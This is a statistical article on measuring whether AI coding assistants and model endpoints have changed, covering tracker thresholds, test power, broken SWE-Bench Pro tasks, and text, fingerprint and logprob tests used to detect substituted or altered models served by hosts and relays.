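MarginLab's published thresholds for a significant change were 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The first agrees with the formula, but the other two are lower than it gives. A different pass rate can't explain this, because a rate of 70% would give 4.8 points for 350 runs but 12.7 for 50. Uncertainty in the baseline can't explain it either, because it would make the thresholds higher. Running the same tasks every day can justify a narrower band, as shown below, but four times as many runs should then halve the threshold, from 4.8 points to 2.4. That is close to the published 2.3 but doesn't match it, so the reason for the difference remains unclear. If the simple formula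 is right, an unchanged assistant would cross the lower thresholds about 7% of the time in a weekly test and 8% in a monthly one, instead of the intended 5%.

### The January 2026 claim

In late January 2026, a Hacker News user reported that MarginLab's tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about four points over the past month. The thread drew hundreds of comments. Many commenters treated the figure as proof of what they already suspected, while others questioned the statistics.

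The baseline was 58%, and the pass rate over the latest 655 runs was 54%. If the baseline is exactly right, only the later figure has an error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{655}} = 0.0193$$

The drop of 0.04 is then 2.07 standard errors. An unchanged assistant would produce a difference at least this large about 4% of the time, so the result narrowly passes the usual 5% test.

But a baseline is also a measurement. If it came from another 655 runs, both figures have errors, and their variances add:

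$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.58 \times 0.42}{655} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{655}} = 0.0274$$

The same drop is now only 1.46 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a change at least as large in either direction about 14% of the time, so the result fails the test. The 95% interval for the true change runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine.

After looking at the charts, one commenter in the Hacker News thread objected that MarginLab appeared to draw an interval around one pass rate and check whether the other fell outside it, when it should have calculated an interval for the difference. For a four-point drop over 655 runs to be significant by that method, the baseline would have needed more than 5,000 runs. At 50 tasks a day, those runs would have taken over three months, but Claude Opus 4.5, the model in use at the time, was only about two months old.

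Another commenter asked why the chart began on 8 January, and whether scores were unusually high then. If an operator picks a high-scoring week as the baseline, later scores will tend to be lower even when nothing has changed. The operator may not have done that here, since any new tracker needs a start date.

A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team replied in the thread that a harness fault had entered the product on 26 January and that the company had reversed it on 28 January. This confirms that something went wrong, but it is a poor explanation for a month-long decline. Three days of testing would supply at most 150 of the 655 runs, so the pass rate on those days would have had to fall by about 17 points to lower the monthly average by four. A fall that large would have been visible in the results for those three days alone, because the band for 150 runs was about eight points either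 way. A monthly average is good for detecting small, lasting declines but not short, severe ones.

The January figures therefore don't establish whether Claude Code got worse over the month or stayed the same, because the test had little chance of detecting a drop this size.

### How many runs does a four-point drop take?

A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. A tracker with a threshold of 13.8 points will report a true 13.8-point drop only about half the time, because chance makes the observed drop smaller than the true one about as often as larger.

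Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. For this, the true drop has to exceed the threshold by another 0.84 standard errors, making 2.80 in all. If the baseline is known exactly, the number of runs needed to detect a drop of size $d$ is about:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \; p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

For a drop of four points from 58%, this gives $7.84 \times 0.2436 / 0.0016$, or about 1,200 runs. If the operator also has to estimate the baseline, the variance of the difference doubles, and each period needs about 2,400 runs. At 50 tasks a day, the test takes 24 days if the baseline is known. Otherwise it takes 48 days to measure the baseline and another 48 to measure the later period.

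The table shows the smallest drop, in percentage points, that a test at the 5% level can detect with 80% power when the pass rate is about 56%.

| Runs | 95% band | Detectable drop, baseline known exactly | Detectable drop, baseline from as many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (one day) | 13.8 | 20 | 28 |
| 350 (one week) | 5.2 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

A single day's score can reveal a breakdown but is almost useless for detecting a four-point decline. Even with a perfectly known baseline of 58%, a one-day test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag such a decline only about 9% of the time. When it did, it would overstate the decline, because the observed drop has to be about 14 points, more than three times the real one, to cross the threshold.

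The same problem affects Brown's results. Brown's baseline for each model version is the median daily score over its first 14 days. If the tracker runs 50 tasks a day, as MarginLab's does, each baseline has a standard error of a little over two points, and the difference between two baselines has a 95% band of about ±6 points. Claude Code's baseline rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7, well outside that band. Codex had baselines of about 58%, 54% and 56% with three successive models. Brown calls this flat and takes it as proof that a newer version isn't necessarily smarter. The figures are consistent with no change, but also with a gain or loss of several points at each release.

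Brown also reports that Claude Code's latest daily score was about 52%, 13 points below its baseline, and calls the drop statistically significant. With 50 tasks and a baseline of 65%, the one-day threshold is 13.2 points, so the drop would narrowly fail the test even if the baseline had no sampling error. The evidence would be strong if the score had stayed near 52% all week, but Brown's account doesn't make clear whether it did. Brown also doesn't say who ran the tasks. Brown sells access to many competing models through one service, and so benefits commercially when readers want to be able to switch between them.

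Frequent releases make precise baselines hard to obtain. Comparing two periods of 2,400 runs each takes 96 days at 50 tasks a day. That is about as long as Brown's entire record, and Codex went through three models in that time. MarginLab always tests the latest release, which keeps its results relevant to users, but each new release may make the old baseline obsolete before the operator has measured it precisely.

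### Running the same tasks again

The calculations so far assume that the task for each run is drawn independently from one large pool. A tracker with a fixed set of 50 tasks runs the same tasks repeatedly, which increases the error in one way and reduces it in another.

The first effect makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose an assistant passes 28 of 50 tasks one Monday and 22 of the same 50 a week later. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of tasks, a gap this large would arise by chance about 23% of the time. A *paired comparison* uses the change in each task's result. Suppose 9 tasks went from pass to fail, 3 went from fail to pass, and 38 did not change. If the assistant itself has not changed, each of the 12 switches is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 has a probability of about 15%. This is still not enough for an alarm, but it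 is stronger evidence from the same 100 runs.

Pairing helps because some tasks are harder than others. If task $i$ has its own pass probability $p_i$, the variance of a single run has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \text{variance of } p_i \text{ across tasks}$$

The first part is random variation between runs of the same task. The second comes from the choice of tasks, and it cancels when the operator compares the same tasks in two periods.

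Suppose the assistant passes half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 22% of the time. The average is 56%, and the total variance of 0.2464 splits into 0.1308 from luck and 0.1156 from the choice of tasks. Counting only the variance from luck shrinks the band for 1,400 runs from 2.6 points to 1.9. Detecting a four-point drop with 80% power then takes about 640 runs against a known baseline, or about 1,280 per period against an estimated one, roughly half as many as with the total variance.

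The second effect limits what the operator can conclude. Running 50 tasks 28 times gives 1,400 results, but they cover only 50 different tasks. The repeated runs of one task form a *cluster*, because an easy task will tend to pass every time. In the example, the four-week score is accurate to within about 1.9 points for these 50 tasks, but only to within about 9.6 points as an estimate of how the assistant would do on coding tasks of this kind in general. Repeating the same tasks more times would hardly improve that estimate.

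Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for model evaluations, recommends both comparing models question by question and allowing for clusters of related questions. SWE-Bench Pro could have clusters of a second kind, since several tasks may come from one software project. An update that makes an assistant worse at that project could then cause a group of failures that look independent.

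Runs are also clustered by day, since all 50 runs on a given day may share the same Claude Code release and the same busy servers. An operator can allow for this by treating each day's score as one observation and dividing the standard deviation of the daily scores by the square root of the number of days. If 28 daily scores have a standard deviation of 5.1 points, the standard error of their average is about 1.0 point. This standard error reflects both the precision gained by repeating the same tasks and any extra variation between days. The calculation still assumes that one day's conditions don't carry over to the next, which a fault lasting a week would violate.

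A commenter in the Hacker News thread who identified himself as a co-author of SWE-bench, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the scores. That would be 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day, enough to detect a four-point drop within a day if the baseline were accurate. Using more tasks would also reduce the second problem, the error from the choice of tasks, which would fall from about 9.4 points to 3.8 in the example above. The drawback is cost, since the tracker would need 30 to 60 times as many runs. Testing every day also creates more opportunities for false alarms, however many tasks there are.

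### What broken tasks do to the score

All of this assumes that pass and fail results correctly show whether the assistant did the task properly. OpenAI checked this assumption for SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026, after frontier models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

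An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, hidden tests and past attempts by models, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one several times with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and based on their judgements, 249 were broken (34.1%). Neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed some faults.

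OpenAI found four main kinds of fault:

- tests that insist on details the instructions never mention, and so reject working code;
- instructions that leave out something the tests require;
- tests that check too little, and so accept incomplete code;
- instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour.

OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation that others adopt SWE-Bench Pro. The company also competes on this benchmark, but its criticism applies to its own scores as much as to its rivals'.

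A model never solves impossible tasks, so they can't show a decline, though they don't create false drops either. Suppose 30% of the tasks always give the same result, however well the assistant is working. A four-point drop on the remaining tasks then lowers the overall score by only 2.8 points. By the simple formula, the number of runs needed to detect the drop against a known baseline doubles from about 1,200 to about 2,400. A paired comparison needs only about 43% more runs, because tasks that never vary add no noise to it.

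However, not all broken tasks are so predictable. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, but the best models reached 80.3%. If OpenAI's estimate is right, they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete work. In others, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the project's own solution in its training data.

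If MarginLab's sample had the same share of broken tasks as the full benchmark, 30%, about 15 of its 50 tasks would be broken. The actual share could be higher or lower. MarginLab chose the tasks to limit the effect of solutions that models had seen in training, which doesn't necessarily remove tasks with faulty tests.

Overly strict tests can also make a harmless change look like a loss of quality, as happened in 2023 when the Markdown marks lowered GPT-4's programming score. If a hidden test requires a function name that the instructions don't mention, a pass will become a failure when an update leads the assistant to choose a different but equally good name. More runs will only increase confidence in a drop that no user would notice.

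## How can ordinary text replies show that a model has changed?

A benchmark score can fall because of a harmless change, such as a new function name that fails a hidden test. An operator who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed can ignore correctness and apply a two-sample test to the replies. This requires only text, so it works on endpoints that return no logprobs.

### One question, 200 replies

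Suppose a monitor sends the prompt "Pick a colour: red, blue or green. Answer with one word" 100 times in May and 100 times in June. These counts are invented:

| | Blue | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| June | 45 | 25 | 30 |

No colour is a wrong answer, but models tend to favour some options over others, and their preferences differ. If nothing changed between May and June, the best estimate of the expected counts is the average of the two rows: 52.5 blue, 25 red and 22.5 green. Pearson's chi-squared statistic squares each count's distance from its expected value, divides by the expected value and adds up the results:

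$$\chi^2 = 2\times\frac{7.5^2}{52.5} + 0 + 2\times\frac{7.5^2}{22.5} = 7.14$$

With three options, chance alone produces a value at least this large about 2.8% of the time, so a monitor with a 5% threshold would report a change.

Counting works here because there are only three expected replies. A 50-word reply almost never occurs twice, so a monitor that uses longer text has to measure how similar two replies are.

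### Model Equality Testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares an endpoint's replies with those from a reference. In the main version, each of 25 prompts contains a 100-character Wikipedia fragment in one of five languages and an instruction to continue the paragraph. For each prompt, the tester collects ten continuations of up to 50 tokens from the reference and ten from the endpoint, all at temperature 1, which gives 250 replies from each. The reference can be an open-weight model on the tester's own machines. For a closed model, it can be the official API if the tester is checking a reseller, or the endpoint's earlier replies if the tester is looking for a change over time.

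The *Hamming kernel* measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where they have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum length, and the software pads shorter replies to reach it. If each word is one token, "a red car" and "a blue car" match at two positions. "A red car" and "a fast red car" match only at the first, because the extra word shifts the rest.

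The test then averages the similarity over pairs of replies to the same prompt and calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{old,old}} + \bar{k}_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{old,new}}$$

If both samples come from one distribution, replies resemble those in the other sample about as much as those in their own, so the MMD is close to zero. In the colour example, two replies either match or don't. Leaving out pairs of a reply with itself, 43.94% of May pairs match, as do 34.85% of June pairs and 37.75% of pairs with one reply from each month. The MMD is therefore 0.4394 + 0.3485 − 2 × 0.3775 = 0.0329.

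To test whether such a value is unusually large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the pooled replies and recalculates the MMD, which gives a p-value. In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues could draw 1,000 fresh pairs of samples from the reference model instead of shuffling. They checked the shuffling method on two models and found similar power.

The Hamming kernel can miss some differences completely because it compares replies one position at a time. It can't distinguish a model that writes "red car" and "blue van" equally often from one that writes "red van" and "blue car" equally often. A kernel that counts only identical replies would detect any difference with enough samples, but a small sample may contain no identical replies. In practice, the Hamming kernel needed the fewest samples for nearly every kind of change, and its median power was 77.4% with ten replies per prompt.

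The median does not show the large differences between models. This table shows how often the test reported a difference from the full-precision model at a 5% threshold. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text so it can later recognise the text as its own.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
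| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Llama-3.1 8B, the test detected the switch to 8-bit weights barely more often than it raised false alarms. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence against quantization unless someone has measured how often the test detects it on the monitored model, which requires access to the weights.

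The tester also needs to see individual tokens to get these results. Many APIs return only text, so the tester has to compare characters, which is harder. For Llama-3 8B, comparing characters lowered the detection rate for 4-bit weights from 93% to 38%, although collecting 50 replies per prompt instead of ten raised it to nearly 100%.

Prompts can reveal an update even when they don't resemble the task it affects. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, and after one pass the Wikipedia prompts revealed the change more than half the time. This is good for a monitor that uses generic prompts, but an alarm on those prompts doesn't show which tasks the update has affected.

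### Thirty-one endpoints in 2024

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine hosts. The hosts claimed that each endpoint served one of four Llama models from Meta. A host might reasonably run the weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so an endpoint failed only if its replies differed from the model's replies at both precisions. Each test cost less than a dollar.

Eleven endpoints failed the test: all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. In three published continuations of one prompt about a book, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year every time, while Meta's weights gave varying details. Either a lower temperature or different weights could make text less varied, and the test can't distinguish between these causes.

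All four endpoints at Together AI passed. Percy Liang, one of the paper's three authors, co-founded the company. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication. A pass is weak evidence in any case, because under the audit's rules the test detected 8-bit versions of the two smaller models in no more than 12% of trials. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5, also warns that a pass doesn't guarantee that a seller is serving the right model.

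### Comparing the length and tone of replies

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduce each reply to a single number, such as its length in words, and compare two sets of numbers with the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. For every possible length $x$, the test compares the share $F(x)$ of old texts that have at most $x$ words with the same share of new texts. The statistic is the largest gap:

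$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x) \right|$$

If 40% of the old texts and 60% of the new ones have at most 100 words, $D$ is at least 0.20. With $n$ texts in each set, a $D$ above about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ is significant at the 5% level. This threshold is 0.19 for 100 texts per set and 0.013 for 22,000.

The researchers asked five older OpenAI models to write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured about a dozen features of the texts. Word count and the number of long words distinguished the models just as well as more elaborate measures of psychological style did. The number of common verbs was unreliable at every sample size. An operator who tests many features at once gets more false alarms. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so testing ten features lowers a 5% threshold to 0.5%.

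Dima and colleagues compared sets of 8,800 to 22,000 texts, far more than are needed to detect a complete change of model. One feature they compared was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to the older model GPT-2. On this feature, the gap between text-davinci-003 and its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was 0.365, nearly twice the threshold for detecting a change with sets of 100 texts.

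The larger samples help when an update arrives while the monitor is still collecting replies. If only 3% of the texts come from the new model, the expected gap is 3% as large as it would be if they all did. Dima and colleagues tested this by comparing collections that mixed texts from the two models in different proportions. Using word count, they detected a difference of three percentage points in the mixture in 97% of comparisons with 11,000 texts per collection, and a two-point difference in 84% with 22,000.

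A real monitor would probably do worse near these limits. With 11,000 texts, the success rate dropped from 97% for a three-point difference to zero for a two-point one. With independent samples, the rate would fall more gradually, and small differences would still trigger an occasional alarm. The abrupt drop suggests that the collections shared many texts, whereas a monitor compares old texts with entirely new ones.

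The method can also detect a hidden instruction. Llama 3 70B wrote 3,000 book reviews with an ordinary system prompt and 3,000 with each of two altered prompts. One altered prompt told the model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever", and the other used "the brightest and happiest" instead. The individual reviews looked normal. On a scale from −1 to +1, average sentiment was 0.58 with the ordinary prompt, 0.42 with the gloomy one and 0.48 with the cheerful one, and all three differences were statistically significant. The cheerful prompt also lowered sentiment, so the direction of a shift doesn't reliably indicate its cause.

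### Stability Monitor

Thousands of long texts are too many for a check that runs every few hours. Stability Monitor, built by Leshin and colleagues, makes 800 requests of a few tokens each for every fingerprint, using the same prompts for all endpoints. Software then converts each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

For each prompt, the system calculates the *energy distance* between the old embeddings $X$ and the new ones $Y$:

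$$E = 2\,\overline{\lVert X-Y\rVert} - \overline{\lVert X-X'\rVert} - \overline{\lVert Y-Y'\rVert}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of replies. The formula has the same structure as the MMD, but with the signs reversed because it uses distances instead of similarities. The system adds up the results for all prompts and computes a p-value by shuffling old and new replies within each prompt. It combines evidence from successive fingerprints, so several weak signals can together trigger an alarm. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

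Leshin and colleagues tested the system by hosting models themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | 1 |
| Serving software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Quantization | Qwen2.5-14B, 16-bit to 8-bit | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

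Collecting eighteen fingerprints takes 14,400 requests and, with hourly checks, most of a day, so small changes in sampling can go unnoticed for that long. The system raised one alarm per change and none before it, which is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how often it would raise false alarms over months on an unchanged endpoint. The quantization result also may not carry over to other models, because the Hamming test's success varied so much between them.

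The system also monitored several hosts of Kimi K2 in late 2025. The near-constant alarms at DeepInfra could have occurred even if the host wasn't repeatedly updating the model. If a host spreads requests over machines with different hardware or software, each fingerprint may sample a different mixture of them. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that is always somewhat unstable. The December alarm at Parasail is better evidence of a change, because the host confirmed the hardware switch behind it.

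The hosts' replies also differed consistently from one another. Over two days in November, the fingerprints of each host in the comparison resembled each other more than they resembled any other host's. The service therefore also compares each host with the pooled replies of the others. This can reveal a host that drifts away from the group, but it would miss a change that all hosts made together.

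Three of the paper's four authors work at Project VAIL, which runs Stability Monitor and publishes its results on the Stability Arena website, so they were evaluating their own service. Parasail's statement is the only outside confirmation of an alarm that they report.

### Five questions with fixed options

A relay is a service that resells access to models and forwards each request to a provider. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, check relays with questions much like the colour prompt. Their method, *distributional fingerprint auditing*, uses five prompts, two in Chinese and three in English, that ask the model to choose from a fixed set of options. They count replies that match no option as a separate category, so the results also show when a model ignores the format. The researchers store 1,000 replies to each prompt from a trusted endpoint,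 then send each prompt to the relay 50 times, for a total of 250 requests.

A chi-squared test gives a p-value $p_j$ for each of the $J$ prompts, and the *Cauchy combination test* merges them:

$$T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \tan\!\left[\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right], \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T$$

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to the sum, while a very small one adds a large amount, so one revealing prompt can outweigh several uninformative ones. Suppose the colour prompt gives a p-value of 0.028 and four other prompts give 0.5 each. The combined p-value is 0.13, too weak for an alarm. If the colour prompt gave 0.001 instead, the combined p-value would be 0.005.

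Miao and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. They covered all 240 substitutions in which a relay claims to serve one of these models but serves another. The average p-value was about 0.5 to 0.6 when the relay served the model it claimed to serve, and mostly between 0.0001 and 0.001 when it didn't. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 served as GLM-5.3, with an average p-value of about 0.005.

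For the four models the researchers examined more closely, over 99.5% of decisions were correct with 250 requests. But this average weights 16 cases equally, and 15 of them are substitutions, so a test that flagged every endpoint would score 94%. The result is good evidence that the method detects substitutions, but it provides little evidence about how often the method raises false alarms.

The researchers then kept the right model in place and changed its settings, trying up to 26 changes on each of the four models. Under minor changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time, but the other three models often failed under some of these changes. DeepSeek's model passed no more than 1% of audits when it was given instructions such as to answer in lowercase or in JSON. Yet under some larger changes, both DeepSeek's model and Claude passed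 every time.

A monitor that looks for any lasting change should raise an alarm when a provider alters its system prompt, but treating that alarm as proof of a swapped model would wrongly accuse an honest relay. Several newer methods try to tolerate ordinary differences in serving. *KBF* (2026) criticizes Model Equality Testing as too sensitive to these differences and compares answers at temperature zero, which they alter less often. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether replies fit any of the legitimate ways to serve a model. Its test met its false-alarm target on all 26 honest endpoints and could detect a relay that sent 10% of requests to another model.

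### Estimating how much traffic goes elsewhere

Miao and colleagues' method can also estimate what share of requests a relay sends to a substitute. In the colour example, suppose a tester suspects that some of June's replies came from a cheaper model. When asked directly, that model picks blue 20 times in 100, red 25 times and green 55 times (also invented). If a share $\pi$ of requests goes to it, the expected shares of blue and green are:

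$$\text{blue} = 0.60 - 0.40\pi, \qquad \text{green} = 0.15 + 0.40\pi$$

June's shares of 0.45 and 0.30 both give $\pi = 0.375$. This is the method's estimate because it makes the observed counts most likely. With only 100 replies, the 95% interval for $\pi$ runs from about 0.17 to 0.58, even if the tester knows both models' preferences exactly.

The full method combines all five prompts. If the substitute is unknown, the method tries every model on a list of candidates and keeps the best fit. In simulations that drew replies from stored fingerprints and sent half of the requests to the substitute, the typical error was about six percentage points with 50 replies per prompt and three points with 200. The simulations kept the share constant and always included the true substitute on the list. A live endpoint may have no second model. An added instruction that made the original model choose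 green more often could produce the same June counts, and the calculation would still return 37.5%.

### Does the change matter?

None of these tests shows whether the new replies are worse. The 2024 audit gives some idea of how often a detected difference comes with a loss of quality, because one set of prompts consisted of 20 programming problems from the benchmark HumanEval. For Llama-3.1 8B, Gao and colleagues report both whether the replies to these prompts differed from those of Meta's weights and how often the code worked:

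| Source | Flagged as different | Working code |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's weights, 32-bit | – | 67% |
| Meta's weights, 16-bit | – | 39% |
| Azure | No | 72% |
| Together AI | No | 66% |
| DeepInfra | No | 64% |
| Fireworks | Yes | 68% |
| Amazon Bedrock | Yes | 52% |
| Groq | Yes | 26% |
| Perplexity | Yes | 6% |

Fireworks failed the test but solved the problems as well as Meta's 32-bit weights did. Groq and Perplexity did worse than the weights at either precision. Amazon scored between the two precisions, which the audit treats as equally faithful, so its endpoint had changed but hadn't clearly degraded. The scores at the two precisions differ by 28 points, so a score on 20 problems can vary that much even when the host is honest.

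Across the pairs of sources that Gao and colleagues compared, the MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gap, but it didn't show which source was better. They suggest that users check quality by hand when the MMD is large.

Whether a change matters also depends on which of the model's behaviors the customer relies on. *AgentProv* (2026) tests which of several equivalent tools a model chooses to call. On one endpoint for Qwen3-8B, Model Equality Testing and another text-based test both found a difference, but the endpoint's tool choices matched the reference. A developer whose agent mainly calls tools might safely ignore that difference, but it could matter to a publisher that needs a consistent writing style.

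Dima and colleagues concede that detecting a change with generic text has limited value in many uses. They think it is most useful for debugging, because a developer whose application starts misbehaving can check whether the model changed at the same time. To find out whether the model also got worse, the developer needs scores from a fixed prompt suite before and after the change. The developer has to run the suite while everything still seems to be working, because the provider may no longer offer the old version by the time the monitor detects a change.

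## Can a single token reveal a change?

The text-based tests need about 250 to 800 requests per comparison, too many for an hourly check of dozens of endpoints. A *canary task* is a much cheaper prompt that an operator sends often, solely to check whether something has changed. The two cheapest canaries use a prompt of one or two tokens and request a single token in reply. One uses the log probabilities that some APIs return with the token. The other needs only text, but it requires prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply.

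### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues call the first method *logprob tracking*. The monitor repeatedly sends the letter "x", caps the reply at one token, and stores the logprobs of the likeliest tokens, ignoring which token the endpoint actually chose. The logprobs fluctuate slightly between requests, so the monitor averages each token's logprob over $N$ requests in each of two periods. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference between the averages:

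$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{\,\text{old}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{new}}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the average logprob of token $i$, and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appear in either period. Because the API lists only the top few tokens, a token near the bottom of the list may be missing from some replies. When a token is missing, the monitor uses the lowest logprob in that reply, since the true value can't be higher.

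Suppose a monitor sends "x" four times in May and four times in June, and three tokens appear in every reply. The values are invented:

| Token | May logprobs | June logprobs | May average | June average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | −0.50, −0.51, −0.49, −0.50 | −0.55, −0.57, −0.56, −0.56 | −0.50 | −0.56 | 0.06 |
| "It" | −1.62, −1.59, −1.61, −1.58 | −1.49, −1.47, −1.50, −1.46 | −1.60 | −1.48 | 0.12 |
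| "The" | −2.31, −2.28, −2.30, −2.31 | −2.32, −2.34, −2.33, −2.33 | −2.30 | −2.33 | 0.03 |

The statistic is (0.06 + 0.12 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.07. To check whether noise could explain it, the monitor pools the eight replies and splits them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. For each token, all the May values lie on one side of all the June values, so only the real split and its mirror image give a statistic as large as 0.07. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or 2.9%. With ten replies per period, as in Chauvin and colleagues' experiments, an equally clean separation would give a p-value of about 1 in 92,000.

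### Why one token is usually enough

The prompt "x" can reveal an update that targets an unrelated subject, such as programming or medicine, because the model computes the first token of its reply with largely the same weights that it uses for everything else. Fine-tuning and quantization typically alter weights throughout the model. The effects carry through to the final layer, where almost every token's logit shifts slightly. The shift is often too small to change which token ranks highest, so someone reading the reply would notice nothing. But it can be detected in the logprobs once it exceeds the noise in their averages.

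This argument applies to changes in the model or in the software and hardware that run it. A new system prompt is usually detectable too, because the model processes it before the "x". A filter that blocks only certain requests might not change the reply to "x".

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change each method can detect. It takes an open-weight model and produces 58 altered copies. Within each kind of change, the size doubles from one copy to the next:

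| Change | Smallest version | Largest version | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 1 training example | 512 examples | 10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1 training example | 512 examples | 10 |
| Removing the weights closest to zero | 1 in 1,024 | All | 11 |
| Removing weights at random | 1 in 1,024 | All | 11 |
| Adding random noise to each weight | Standard deviation 0.00003 | Standard deviation 1 | 16 |

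LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Pruning means removing weights. The training examples are real conversations between users and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues chose them because they resemble what the models already write, which makes the resulting changes realistic and hard to detect. They also mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic from other users, so that the logprobs fluctuated as they would on a busy server.

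They applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and scored each detection method by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that a method's test statistic is larger when it compares the original model with an altered copy than when it compares two samples from the original. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

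| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Input tokens per test | Output tokens per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | 28 | 20 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | 210,000 | 9,900 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | 29,000 | 20,000 |

The algebra questions are multiple-choice items from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The method measures how much accuracy on each question has changed in either direction, so it detects improvements as well as declines.

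Logprob tracking clearly beats Model Equality Testing. Its overall lead over the algebra questions is less certain because the intervals overlap, but it uses about 500 times fewer output tokens, and hourly checks of GPT-4.1 would cost 14 cents a year. It also detects smaller changes. In the pruning tests, it reached an AUC of 0.9 with as few as 1 in 1,024 weights removed, while the algebra questions needed 1 in 16 removed and Model Equality Testing needed half.

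Longer prompts hardly helped. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest had an AUC only about 0.01 higher than the prompt "x".

All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest model, one step of LoRA training moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning. Even 256 LoRA steps moved them only about as far as a single ordinary step. A LoRA update can alter each block of weights in only a few independent directions (eight in this benchmark), so it is normally smaller than the full update it approximates. A provider that trained for longer or in larger steps would produce a bigger change, which should be easier to detect.

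The benchmark has two weaknesses as evidence about commercial services. The same people created the benchmark and the winning method, and the largest model they tested is much smaller than most commercial models. Detecting changes that no user would notice also raises the AUC. That suits a canary, but a high score doesn't mean that a method finds the changes that matter most.

### Hourly checks on 189 endpoints

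Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints run by ten providers. The study lasted more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million replies. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if the difference was large both in absolute terms and relative to the endpoint's usual fluctuations.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. The third column adds up the time for which they tracked each provider's endpoints:

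| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
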